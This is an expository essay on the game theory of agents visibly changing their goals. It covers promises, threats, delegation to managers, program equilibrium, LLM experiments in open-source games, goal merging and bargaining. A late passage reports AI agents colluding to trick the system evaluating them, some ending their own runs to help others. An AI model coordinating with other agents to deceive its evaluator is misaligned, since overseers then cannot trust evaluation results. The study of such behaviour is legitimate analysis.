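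Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. He gives the example of blushing, which can embarrass people by giving away a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage when others are deciding whether to trust you. In Frank's model, tastes emerge according to how well they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive, and these tastes differ greatly from the ones economists usually assume. Both sides can gain when a conscience makes someone trustworthy, whereas in the threats and hard bargaining that Schelling mostly wrote about, one side's gain tends to be the other's loss.

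### Three conditions

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an artificial agent would want to change its goals:

1. The agent expects the change to pay by its original goals.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its goals.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, and they expect an agent to meet it only when the other two hold. In the earlier model, the second condition means that U(a, r) varies with the response r, and the third allows r to vary with the adopted goals V. An agent that quickly became the most powerful thing in its world would fail the second condition, because it could get what it wanted however others felt about it. An agent whose goals were invisible would fail the third, so the two-line proof would apply.

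The second and third conditions don't guarantee the first. Others may see the new goals and treat the agent worse. Or they may treat it better, but the agent gains less from this than it loses by acting on V.

An example from Miller and colleagues shows why the first condition has to refer to the original goals. A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. Before they arrive, it visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it. This outcome is terrible by its new goals, but the change still succeeds by its original goals, under which paperclips of any colour are valuable.

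### A promise

A promise or threat is *credible* if the agent would want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose that a partner can entrust something to an agent who has promised to return the favour. The payoffs, measured by each one's original goals, are:

| What happens | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partner doesn't trust the agent | 0 | 0 |
| The partner trusts, and the agent keeps the promise | 5 | 5 |
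| The partner trusts, and the agent breaks the promise | 8 | −5 |

If the partner trusts the agent, the agent gets 5 by keeping its promise and 8 by breaking it. The partner can work this out and refuses, so both get 0. The agent would prefer 5 to 0, and its promise to settle for 5 may be sincere, but once the partner has trusted it, it will have no reason to keep the promise.

Now suppose the agent first acquires a sense of guilt that makes breaking a promise worse for it by 4, and that the partner can see this. By the agent's new goals, breaking the promise is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and keeping it is worth 5. The agent will therefore keep its promise, so the partner trusts it, and the agent gets 5 instead of 0 by its original goals. Any guilt above 3 has the same effect. Guilt of exactly 3 leaves the agent indifferent, which is enough if it keeps its promises when indifferent.

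The agent never feels the guilt, because it never breaks the promise. It does give up the 8 it would have got by cheating a partner who trusted it. But nobody trusts an agent that would cheat, so the 8 was never available, just as the villain would never have let an agent with goals U make 100 paperclips.

An agent can have too much guilt. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, keeping the promise would leave the agent with −600. An agent with guilt of 4 breaks its word in that case and keeps it in the other 99, so it averages 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 8 = 5.03. The partner averages 4.90 and is still happy to trust it. An agent with guilt of 1,000 keeps its word even in the ruinous case and averages 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 600 = −1.05, so it would have been better off if nobody had trusted it. By the original goals, the best level of guilt is strong enough to outweigh ordinary temptation but not a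 ruinous loss.

The guilt also has to last until the promise is due, which the three conditions leave out. An agent that could acquire guilt on Monday could perhaps remove it on Tuesday, after its partner has trusted it. Whether it would want to depends on what it has come to dislike. If it dislikes *feeling* guilty, it can remove the feeling and break the promise without discomfort. The partner can safely trust the agent only if it dislikes broken promises themselves, because then it has a reason on Tuesday not to alter itself in a way that would lead to one.

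### A threat

In a deterrence game, a challenger decides whether to enter the agent's territory, and the agent then decides whether to fight.

| What happens | Agent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | 10 | 0 |
| The challenger enters, and the agent yields | 4 | 4 |
| The challenger enters, and the agent fights | 1 | −3 |

The agent can threaten to fight, but once the challenger has entered, fighting would leave the agent 3 worse off than yielding. The challenger therefore ignores the threat, enters and gets 4. If the agent has a visible taste for revenge worth more than 3, it would rather fight than yield. The challenger would then get −3 from entering, so it stays out, and the agent gets 10 instead of 4. Steve Omohundro proposed the same strategy for artificial agents in 2008, in a passage that Miller and colleagues quote. He adds the complication that the opponent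 must believe what the agent reveals about its goals.

An agent with a sense of guilt acts on it every time it keeps a promise it would otherwise have broken, whereas an agent whose taste for revenge deters others from harming it never takes revenge. An observer who saw only the vengeful agent's conduct would take it for a peaceful agent with considerate neighbours.

The two changes also carry different risks. If the partner fails to notice the agent's guilt, the partner doesn't trust it, and the agent gets the same 0 as before. If the challenger fails to notice the taste for revenge and enters, the agent fights and gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have got by yielding. The changes also affect the other player differently. The partner in the promise game gains 5 from the agent's guilt, but the challenger loses 4 from its taste for revenge, so the challenger would like to prevent the change,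 or at least to avoid learning of it in a way that the agent could see.

In both games, the other player cares about the agent's goals only because they affect what the agent will do. The partner wants to know whether the agent will keep its word, and the challenger wants to know whether it will fight. The outcome depends on the agent's goals through its behaviour, so the agent could do as well by binding its later actions in some other way, if one were available.

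Schelling shows how to get the same result by relying on someone else's motives. In his example, one player moves first and either holds back or pushes ahead. If he holds back, the second player's best response gives the first player 3 and the second player 5. If he pushes ahead, the second player can give way, which gives the first player 5 and the second player 1, or resist, which gives the first player 2 and the second player 0. The second player would do better by giving way, so the first player pushes ahead.

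Suppose the second player hands his move irrevocably to a third party who gets 1 from resisting and nothing from giving way. The third party would resist, so the first player holds back and gets 3, while the second player gets 5. Even if the second player has to pay the third party's reward of 2 out of this, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would have got by deciding for himself. Schelling's real examples include using sadists to guard prisoners and giving authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows.

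### Firms that choose their managers' goals

The owner of a firm wants profit, but the manager pursues whatever the owner pays for, so the owner can choose the goals on which the firm acts. John Vickers studied this *strategic delegation* in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) developed it for competing firms. In their model, two owners first write contracts for their managers. The managers see both contracts and then simultaneously choose how much to produce. The owner's interest in profit corresponds to the original goals U, and the manager's goals to V.

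Suppose the firms make the same product at the same unit cost, and the price falls by $1 for each unit they put on the market. At zero output, the price would be $90 above the unit cost. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, their margin on each unit is 90 − q₁ − q₂, and firm 1's profit is q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂).

An owner can distort a manager's goals by paying partly for sales revenue. Revenue doesn't subtract costs, so the manager acts as if each unit cost less than it does. Let s₁ and s₂ be these imaginary discounts per unit for managers 1 and 2. Manager 1's best reply to q₂ is then q₁ = (90 + s₁ − q₂)/2, and manager 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped.

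1. If neither owner distorts, both discounts are zero. Each manager is making a best reply to the other when both make 30 units. The margin is 30, so each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900.
2. If only owner 1 distorts, manager 2 makes (90 − q₁)/2 units, which leaves a margin of (90 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's profit is therefore q₁(90 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is 45. Owner 1 gets this output with a discount of 22.5. Manager 2 makes 22.5 units and the margin is 22.5, so the firms earn 45 × 22.5 = 1012.5 and 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25.
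3. If both distort, solving the two best replies together gives q₁ = (90 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3 and a margin of (90 − s₁ − s₂)/3. Firm 1's profit is the product of these, and owner 1's best discount is s₁ = (90 − s₂)/4. Each owner is making a best reply to the other when both discounts are 18. Each firm then makes 36 units at a margin of 18 and earns 648.

If the unit cost is $90, an $18 discount corresponds to a contract that weights profit at 80% and revenue at 20%.

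Firm 1 gains in the second case because manager 2 makes half a unit less for every extra unit he expects firm 1 to make. But the other owner can do the same. An owner's best discount is above zero whenever the other's is below 90, so both owners distort their managers' goals, and each ends up with 648 instead of 900. An owner who went back to rewarding only profit, while the other kept a discount of 18, would get 576. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the owners choose goals instead of acts. Customers benefit, since the firms now make 72 units between them instead of 60 and sell them at a lower price.

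This result depends on the managers knowing each other's contracts. Fershtman and Judd think this is reasonable because firms seldom rewrite such contracts, and rival managers would learn each other's incentives from repeated dealings. The result also depends on the managers having discretion. If an owner knew exactly what demand would be, he could order his manager to make 30 units no matter what. The other owner could not influence that manager's output and could do no better than making 30 units himself, so both could keep their 900. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners usually don't know demand in advance. They therefore want managers who can respond to the market, and such managers can also respond to a rival's contract.

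How much a firm gains by distorting its manager's goal also depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it asks its manager to maximise profit. In a crowded market, one firm has too little influence to gain much from the distortion. If the example is extended to ten firms, the discount falls from 18 to about 8, and with a hundred firms it is less than 1. So for a change of goals to be worthwhile, an agent must care about others' behaviour and also be able to change that behaviour enough to matter to it.

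The dilemma may disappear if owners have to bargain with managers over the contracts instead of dictating them. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini find that both firms may then return to maximising profit, depending on how the bargaining goes and how similar the firms' products are.

### Why competition on price reverses the result

Suppose instead that the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. When they charge margins of m₁ and m₂ above unit cost, firm 1 sells 45 − m₁ + m₂/2 units and firm 2 sells 45 − m₂ + m₁/2. Each firm sells less when it raises its own price and more when its rival does. If both managers maximise profit, both charge a margin of 30, sell 30 units and earn 900, as before.

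Manager 2's best reply is now m₂ = 22.5 + m₁/4. When firm 1 raises its price by $4, firm 2 raises its own by $1, because it can charge more without losing as many customers. Owner 1 therefore wants a manager who is less eager to sell than a profit-maximiser. A contract that penalises revenue has this effect, since the manager then acts as if each unit cost more than it does. If only owner 1 distorts, its best margin is about 32.1. If both owners distort, both margins are about 32.7.

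| Profits of firms 1 and 2 | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner distorts | 900 and 900 | 900 and 900 |
| Only owner 1 distorts | 1012.5 and 506.25 | 904 and 932 |
| Both owners distort | 648 and 648 | 937 and 937 |

When the firms compete on quantity, an owner gains by making his manager aggressive, because the rival then produces less. This hurts the rival, and when both owners do it, each loses more from the other's change than he gains from his own. When they compete on price, an owner gains by making his manager restrained, because the rival becomes more restrained in turn. This helps the rival, who at first gains even more than the owner who made the change. The two owners' changes therefore reinforce each other, while customers lose. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation moves firms towards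 perfect competition when they choose quantities and towards collusion when they choose prices.

So an agent that considers changing its goals has to ask whether others are about to do the same. Firm 1's owner gains by distorting, given what the other owner does, but should not expect to earn 1012.5. In the promise game, however, a partner who also developed a conscience would not reduce the agent's payoff.

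### When it hurts to be unable to lie

Even if visible guilt about broken promises is useful, going further and becoming incapable of lying can backfire. Miller and colleagues give the example of an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, where only the agent will find out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who isn't sure raids the surrounding fields, which does a little damage.

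If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what the agent says about the castle, so it raids the fields every time. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, the agent will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true. When the castle is weak, the agent can admit this or stay silent. But an agent with a strong castle would have spoken up, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. Either way, the attacker destroys the castle.

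If a raid reduces an agent's utility by 10 and losing the castle reduces it by 100, the agent that can lie loses 10 every time, while the agent that can't lie loses 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50. Being unable to lie would be better only if a raid reduced utility by more than half as much as losing the castle.

Silence reveals the truth through a process called *unraveling*, which can go further when there are more than two possibilities. If castles are graded from one to ten, with ten the strongest, the owner of a grade-ten castle will announce its grade. Anyone who stays silent then has a grade-nine castle at best, so the owner of a grade-nine castle will want to speak too, and so on down the scale.

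The harm comes from combining honesty with a willingness to boast. An agent that could not lie but also hated discussing its defences would be silent about strong and weak castles alike. An attacker who knew this could learn nothing from its silence and would raid only the fields. The agent could then be truthful about everything else. The details of the adopted goals matter a good deal, as the amount of guilt does in the promise game, and a simple rule such as "never lie" may leave the agent worse off than no change.

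### What the ability to change does to reputation

People often keep promises without any feeling of guilt, because they want others to trust them again. This can make a change of goals unnecessary. Suppose that after each round of the promise game there is a 1/2 chance of another, and that nobody trusts an agent again after it breaks its word. Counting the present round, the agent can expect two rounds on average. If it always keeps its promises, it can expect 2 × 5 = 10. If it breaks the first one, it gets 8 and then nothing. It therefore keeps its word purely out of self-interest, and its partners can count on this. (With only a 1/4 chance of another round, honesty would be worth about 6.7, and reputation alone would not be enough.)

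Miller and colleagues point out that being able to change its goals undermines this arrangement for the agent. Suppose it can acquire visible guilt at any time without any loss. It can gain 8 by breaking the first promise, then, if there is another round, acquire the guilt and win back its partners' trust. This gives it 8 plus an average of 5 from later rounds, for a total of 13, compared with 10 from honesty. Its partners can foresee this, so they won't trust it even in the first round unless it already has the guilt.

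If acquiring guilt lowers the agent's payoff by 2, and no one will deal with the agent until it has done so, it can expect 10 − 2 = 8. An otherwise identical agent that could not change its goals would get 10 because of its reputation. Acquiring guilt is still worthwhile, since the agent would otherwise get 0, but it would have been better off if everyone had known from the start that it could not change its goals.

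Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. Everyone would recognise the spell, and casting it leaves the caster somewhat worse off. Before the spell existed, someone on a first date or on trial could simply ask to be believed. Once anyone can cast it, people will wonder why someone hasn't, and they will trust that person less than they did before.

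## Can visible goals make cooperation rational in a one-off encounter?

In the promise game, the agent acts only after its partner has decided whether to trust it. Cooperation is harder when two players choose at the same moment and will never meet again. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example, and smaller payoffs than before make it easier to calculate with:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
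|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists the agent's payoff first. A selfish player cares only about its own payoff. It defects whatever it expects the other player to do, so two selfish players get 1 each.

### How much altruism does it take?

Suppose the agent adopts goals by which an outcome is worth its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's.

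1. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better if w is above 1/4.
2. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is better if w is above 2/3.

An agent needs more altruism to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. If its partner defects, the agent gives up 1 by cooperating and the partner gains 4, but if its partner cooperates, the agent gives up 2 and the partner gains only 3. An agent that gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

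Two agents with weights above 2/3 both cooperate and get 3 each, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to become altruistic. A selfish partner defects whatever the agent's goals are, so its response r(V) is the same for every V, and the two-line proof applies. Against this partner, an agent with a weight above 1/4 cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1, while an agent with a lower weight defects and still gets 1.

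The agent has no better reason to become altruistic if its partner already is. A partner with a weight above 2/3 always cooperates, so a selfish agent gets 5. A partner with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates with anyone it expects to defect, so a visibly selfish agent again gets 5. The choice between selfishness and strong altruism is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original.

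### When one player moves first

Now suppose the partner moves first and the agent sees its move. If both are selfish, the agent will defect whatever the partner does, so the partner defects too.

As in the promise game, the agent can change this by acquiring a visible dislike of betrayal. If its new goals lower the value of betraying a cooperator by more than 2, it will return cooperation but still defect after a defection. A selfish partner can therefore expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the agent gets 3 instead of 1 by its original goals.

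Altruism would not have the same effect here. An agent that put a weight of 0.7 on its partner's payoff would return cooperation, but it would also cooperate after a defection, so a selfish partner would defect and get 5. Any weight high enough to make the agent return cooperation is more than high enough to make it cooperate after a defection.

This depends on the payoffs. Suppose that betraying a cooperator brought 4 instead of 5, and being betrayed brought −2 instead of 0. The agent would then cooperate with a cooperator if its weight were above 1/5, but with a defector only if its weight were above 1. An agent with a weight of 1/2 would therefore act like the conscientious agent, and a selfish partner who could see this would cooperate.

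### Goals that refer to goals

When both players move at once, neither can respond to the other's move. Each can still respond to what it sees of the other's goals, but a selfish player has no reason to, because it does best by defecting against everyone. So for both to cooperate, each player's goals must depend on the other's.

For example, let V be the goals of an agent that wants a high payoff for itself but loses 3 if it defects against a partner who also has goals V. When two such agents meet, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 3 = 2 if the other cooperates. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting 1 − 3 = −2. Both therefore cooperate. Against anyone else, an agent with goals V behaves selfishly. Its payoffs by its original, selfish goals are:

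| Agent's goals | Selfish partner | Partner with altruism above 2/3 | Partner with goals V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Altruism above 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| V | 1 | 5 | 3 |

An agent never does worse by adopting V than by staying selfish, and it does better if its partner has adopted V too. But an agent that expects its partner to stay selfish gains nothing by adopting V, so two selfish agents may both stay selfish.

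V favours only partners with exactly the same goals as the agent. An agent would do better to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with it, as the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" does. But the rule "I cooperate if you are the kind who cooperates with my kind" is circular. To apply it, the agent has to know whether its partner cooperates with the agent's kind. If the partner follows the same rule, that depends on whether the agent cooperates with the partner's kind, which is what the agent is trying to decide. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rule.

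### Caring more about people who care

One way out is to let each player's concern for the other depend on something fixed about the other. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives every player a coefficient between −1 and 1, positive for altruists and negative for spiteful people. If the agent's coefficient is a and its partner's is b, the weight it puts on the partner's payoff is

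(a + λb) / (1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it responds to what the partner is like. The agent's weight depends on the partner's coefficient and not on the partner's weight, so there is no circle.

Levine needed λ to explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the demand. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In the results he used, about half the first players demanded roughly $6, and the second players accepted about 80% of those demands. A fifth demanded about $7 or more, and the second players accepted 65% of those. To match these figures, Levine assumes the middle group was indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand.

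If λ is 0, a person is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand when 3 + 7w = 0, so their weight on the other's payoff, w, is −3/7. But someone that spiteful would prefer to demand $7, which is worth $3.71 to them on average, compared with $3.43 for demanding $6. The middle group demanded $6, so the model fails when λ is 0. With λ above 0, people can reject a $7 demand because it suggests that the person making it is spiteful, without being so spiteful themselves. Levine settled on λ = 0.45.

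That amount of reciprocity (λ = 0.45) is too little to turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above, even if the players can see each other's coefficients. A partner cooperates with a cooperator only if it puts a weight above 2/3 on that player. This requires the partner's coefficient to be above 0.51, however altruistic the agent is. But a partner with that coefficient also puts a weight of more than 0.35 on an agent whose coefficient is 0, which is enough to make it cooperate even when that agent defects. Visible altruism could produce mutual cooperation here only if λ were above 5/7.

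A little altruism can even help the agent exploit its partner. Suppose the partner's coefficient is 0.3 and the agent raises its own from 0 to 0.2. The partner's weight on the agent's payoff rises from 0.21 to 0.27, just enough for the partner to cooperate with a defector. The agent's weight on the partner's payoff is only 0.23, so the agent defects. The agent then gets 5 and the partner gets 0, whereas before they each got 1.

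Levine was trying to describe how people behave rather than advise them. The players in his experiments could not see each other's coefficients and had to infer them from behavior. He estimated that the coefficient was −0.9 for 20% of people, −0.22 for 52% and 0.29 for 28%. In this prisoner's dilemma, even the altruists would put a weight of only about 0.13 on a stranger's payoff, so everyone would defect. This prediction is probably too pessimistic, since people in experiments sometimes cooperate with strangers in one-off games.

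In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) describe a person by a type rather than a single number. A type covers both observable characteristics and personality, and they give a condition for deciding which collections of types fit into one general space of types. Such a condition is useful because defining types only by how they treat one another may not determine how any of them behaves. Their framework also distinguishes true generosity from strategic generosity, which matters in a one-off game because a player who is generous only for the sake of later rewards has no reason to cooperate.

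These models describe what people with such goals do, but do not explain how they come to have them. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues suggest that people learn over a lifetime which preferences to adopt, and show that cooperation can arise this way even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz dealt with the circularity differently in 2004. In his setting, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

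One of his programs cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. The program avoids the circularity because it compares the two texts instead of predicting what the other program will do. But it will defect against a program that differs from it by a single space. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

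*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a less fragile program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell published in 2022. DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against it while it cooperates.

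Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided they can search for long enough proofs. Each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does, but this circularity does not prevent them from finding a proof. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.

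1. Let S be "both programs cooperate".
2. If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. So, by Löb's theorem, S has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and others, developed this approach. The argument as given here ignores the limit on proof length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such a limit.

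Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Two copies of a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect will both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. The proof uses the same four steps, with S as "both programs defect".

Programs that cooperate with their own copies may also fail to cooperate with each other. Tennenholtz's program defects against DupocBot because their code differs, and DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that Tennenholtz's program will cooperate. DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned it 5.

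A player who submits one of these programs still wants only a high payoff. The player doesn't need to change goals, because the program is a commitment and the other side responds to code. DupocBot responds to how the other program will behave. Tennenholtz's program responds only to the other program's text, so it will defect against a program that behaves identically but has a renamed variable.

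In practice, analysing another program's code is difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

### Experiments with language models

Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code.

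They then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, the two agents wrote new programs, which played ten rounds and could read each other's current code as they played. Before writing, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and the earlier results. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some just to maximise their payoff.

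All three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less later, as the agents turned to simple strategies that copy the opponent's last move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which kinds of agent that earned more than average became more common. A population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive ones.

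The experiment gives little evidence about one-off encounters. Players who meet for ten rounds can punish defection in the next round, which gives even selfish players with hidden programs some reason to cooperate. The agents also saw each other's programs but not the prompts that set their goals. The prediction test is more relevant, because a player in a one-off game has to judge from the code alone whether the other will cooperate.

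Duclaux and colleagues instead varied how much information each program received about its opponent, from the opponent's exact code to nothing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more information the programs received, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

### Merging goals

Two agents can also cooperate by adopting the same goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. Each changes its goals to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, because it expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted.

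Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are millions of paperclips for one agent and millions of thumbtacks for the other. An agent that gives both items equal weight has an altruism weight of 1. Both agents then cooperate and get 3 million of each item instead of 1 million. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences", because the weight that one agent takes off paperclips is added to them in the other's goals.

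Giving the two goals equal weight doesn't always benefit both agents. Suppose the agents can together make 100 paperclips, 60 thumbtacks, or any proportional mixture, but would make 20 of each if they quarrelled. With equal weights, they make 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks, so the thumbtack maximiser would have done better to quarrel. If the weight on thumbtacks is above 5/8, they make only thumbtacks, and at exactly 5/8 they don't care which they make. A better goal for both would be to maximise the product of the two quantities, which leads them to make 50 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. Equal weighting also depends on the units, since counting thumbtacks by the box would change the result.

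Even when merging would benefit both, neither wants to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the paperclip maximiser adopts the merged goals and the thumbtack maximiser does not, there will be no paperclips and 5 million thumbtacks. The thumbtack maximiser then has no reason to follow, since following would reduce the thumbtacks to 3 million. Changing simultaneously doesn't help if each agent can still back out, because backing out is better for each, whatever the other does. They need a mechanism that makes both changes or neither. Alternatively, each could adopt goals that give weight to the other's product only if it can verify that the other has done the same.

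The agents also have to verify that the change will last. An agent with merged goals would not want to go back to its old ones, but Miller and colleagues point out that it could have planted a virus before the merger to restore them anyway. Each agent therefore has to check the other for such devices, and perhaps itself as well. These checks use resources, which reduces the gain from merging.

Merging can also expose the original goals to later changes. Miller and colleagues imagine that the two allies meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their merged goals, the extra thumbtacks from working together could outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to destroy paperclips after accepting two changes, each an improvement by the goals it had at the time.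 It could have prevented this by making the merged goals include a strong aversion to any further change that was worse by its original goals. But other agents will trust it less if its earlier goals have left it an easy way to change again.

### Twins

If the psychological twins in the first prisoner's dilemma follow evidential or functional decision theory, they cooperate without changing their goals or learning about each other's. Each needs to know only that the other reasons in the same way. Suppose an agent follows evidential decision theory and thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting. It cooperates if q is above 5/7, even if it cares nothing for its partner.

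Twins who follow causal decision theory defect if they are selfish, but they cooperate if both have the goals V described above, because cooperating serves those goals better whatever the other twin does. Causal decision theorists can also cooperate by submitting Tennenholtz's program, because each player's code has a causal effect on what the other's program does. Only twins who can neither change their goals nor submit a program have to rely on the correlation between their choices.

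It can be hard to tell these kinds of cooperation apart from the outside, especially among copies of one AI model, which may share both goals and ways of reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together to trick the system evaluating them. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, which seemed irrational for each agent. Concern for the other agents or correlated reasoning would explain this. But the agents may have shared a single goal, such as that some agent should beat the evaluator. In that case they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that ended its own run gave up nothing it wanted.

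## How do an agent's goals affect what it gets in bargaining and under threat?

Two parties who bargain usually have many possible deals that both would prefer to no deal, but they disagree about which one to make. The deal they reach can depend on what each is known to want and on how each feels about the risk of ending up with nothing.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the result of bargaining. Each party's gain from a deal is its utility from the deal minus the utility it would have if the talks failed. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains. The arbitrary scale of a utility function doesn't affect the solution, because doubling all of one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the same deal with the highest one.

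Suppose an agent and a partner are dividing $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. The agent's utility from x dollars is xᵃ, and the partner's utility from the rest is (100 − x)ᵇ.

1. The solution is the x that makes xᵃ(100 − x)ᵇ as large as possible.
2. The logarithm of this product, a log x + b log(100 − x), is highest at the same x. Its slope there is zero, so a/x = b/(100 − x).
3. Solving for x gives the agent 100a/(a + b) dollars.

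If a and b are both 1, each party gets $50. If a is 1 and b is 1/2, the agent gets about $67 and the partner about $33.

A partner with b = 1/2 is averse to risk. Its utility is the square root of its money, so it would be as happy with a certain $25 as with an even chance of $100 or nothing. This weakens its bargaining position because holding out for more risks losing the deal. At an even split, the agent would accept a 2% risk of failure to gain one more dollar, but the partner would accept only a 1% risk. If the agent gets $67 and the partner $33, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when the possible deals are riskless, a party always does at least as well under Nash's formula against a more risk-averse opponent.

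The partner could therefore gain by visibly becoming indifferent to risk. Its share would rise from $33 to $50, which is better by its original goals too. But it would then act on its new goals outside the bargain as well. For example, it would trade its $50 for an even chance of $110 or nothing, which is worse by its original goals than its original $33 share. It would avoid this if it changed its goals only for bargaining.

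If an arbitrator applies Nash's formula to whatever the parties tell him, they can lie about their goals instead of changing them. Crawford and Varian found in 1979 that when a single good is being divided, a party who can claim any degree of risk aversion does best to claim none, whatever the other party claims. Both therefore claim none and split the good equally, regardless of their real attitudes to risk. Sobel showed in 1981 that with several goods, the possible results of such lying include the divisions the parties would reach by starting with equal shares and trading at market prices.

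### The agent that must have 80

Miller and colleagues consider a cruder change, in which an agent comes to find any share below $80 of the $100 unbearable. An ordinary partner will probably let it have the $80, since $20 is better than nothing. But if both parties have such goals, no division satisfies them and both get nothing. If two ordinary agents split the money evenly, the results in dollars are:

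| | Partner is ordinary | Partner is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is ordinary | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Agent is tough | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better by being tough if its partner is ordinary, and by being ordinary if its partner is tough. Suppose many agents choose their goals without knowing whom they will meet, and a share p of them become tough.

1. A tough agent gets 80 from ordinary partners and nothing from tough ones, so it averages 80(1 − p).
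2. An ordinary agent averages 20p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 30p.
3. If one kind did better, more agents would choose it. The two averages are equal when 80 − 80p = 50 − 30p, which makes p equal to 0.6.

In this equilibrium, 60% of agents are tough and every agent averages $32, compared with $50 if all stayed ordinary. The difference comes from the 36% of meetings in which two tough agents face each other and waste the whole $100.

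Agents lose less on average when the tough ones demand less. If tough agents insist on d dollars, where d is above 50, the same steps show that the share of tough agents is (d − 50)/50 and the average payoff is d(100 − d)/50 dollars. When they insist on $60, only 20% of agents are tough and the average payoff is $48.

### Racing to commit

The result changes if one party can see the other's goals before settling its own. An agent facing a partner who is already tough does best by staying ordinary and taking $20. So whichever party becomes tough first, and lets the other see it, gets $80. Each therefore has a reason to become tough quickly, a contest known as a *commitment race*.

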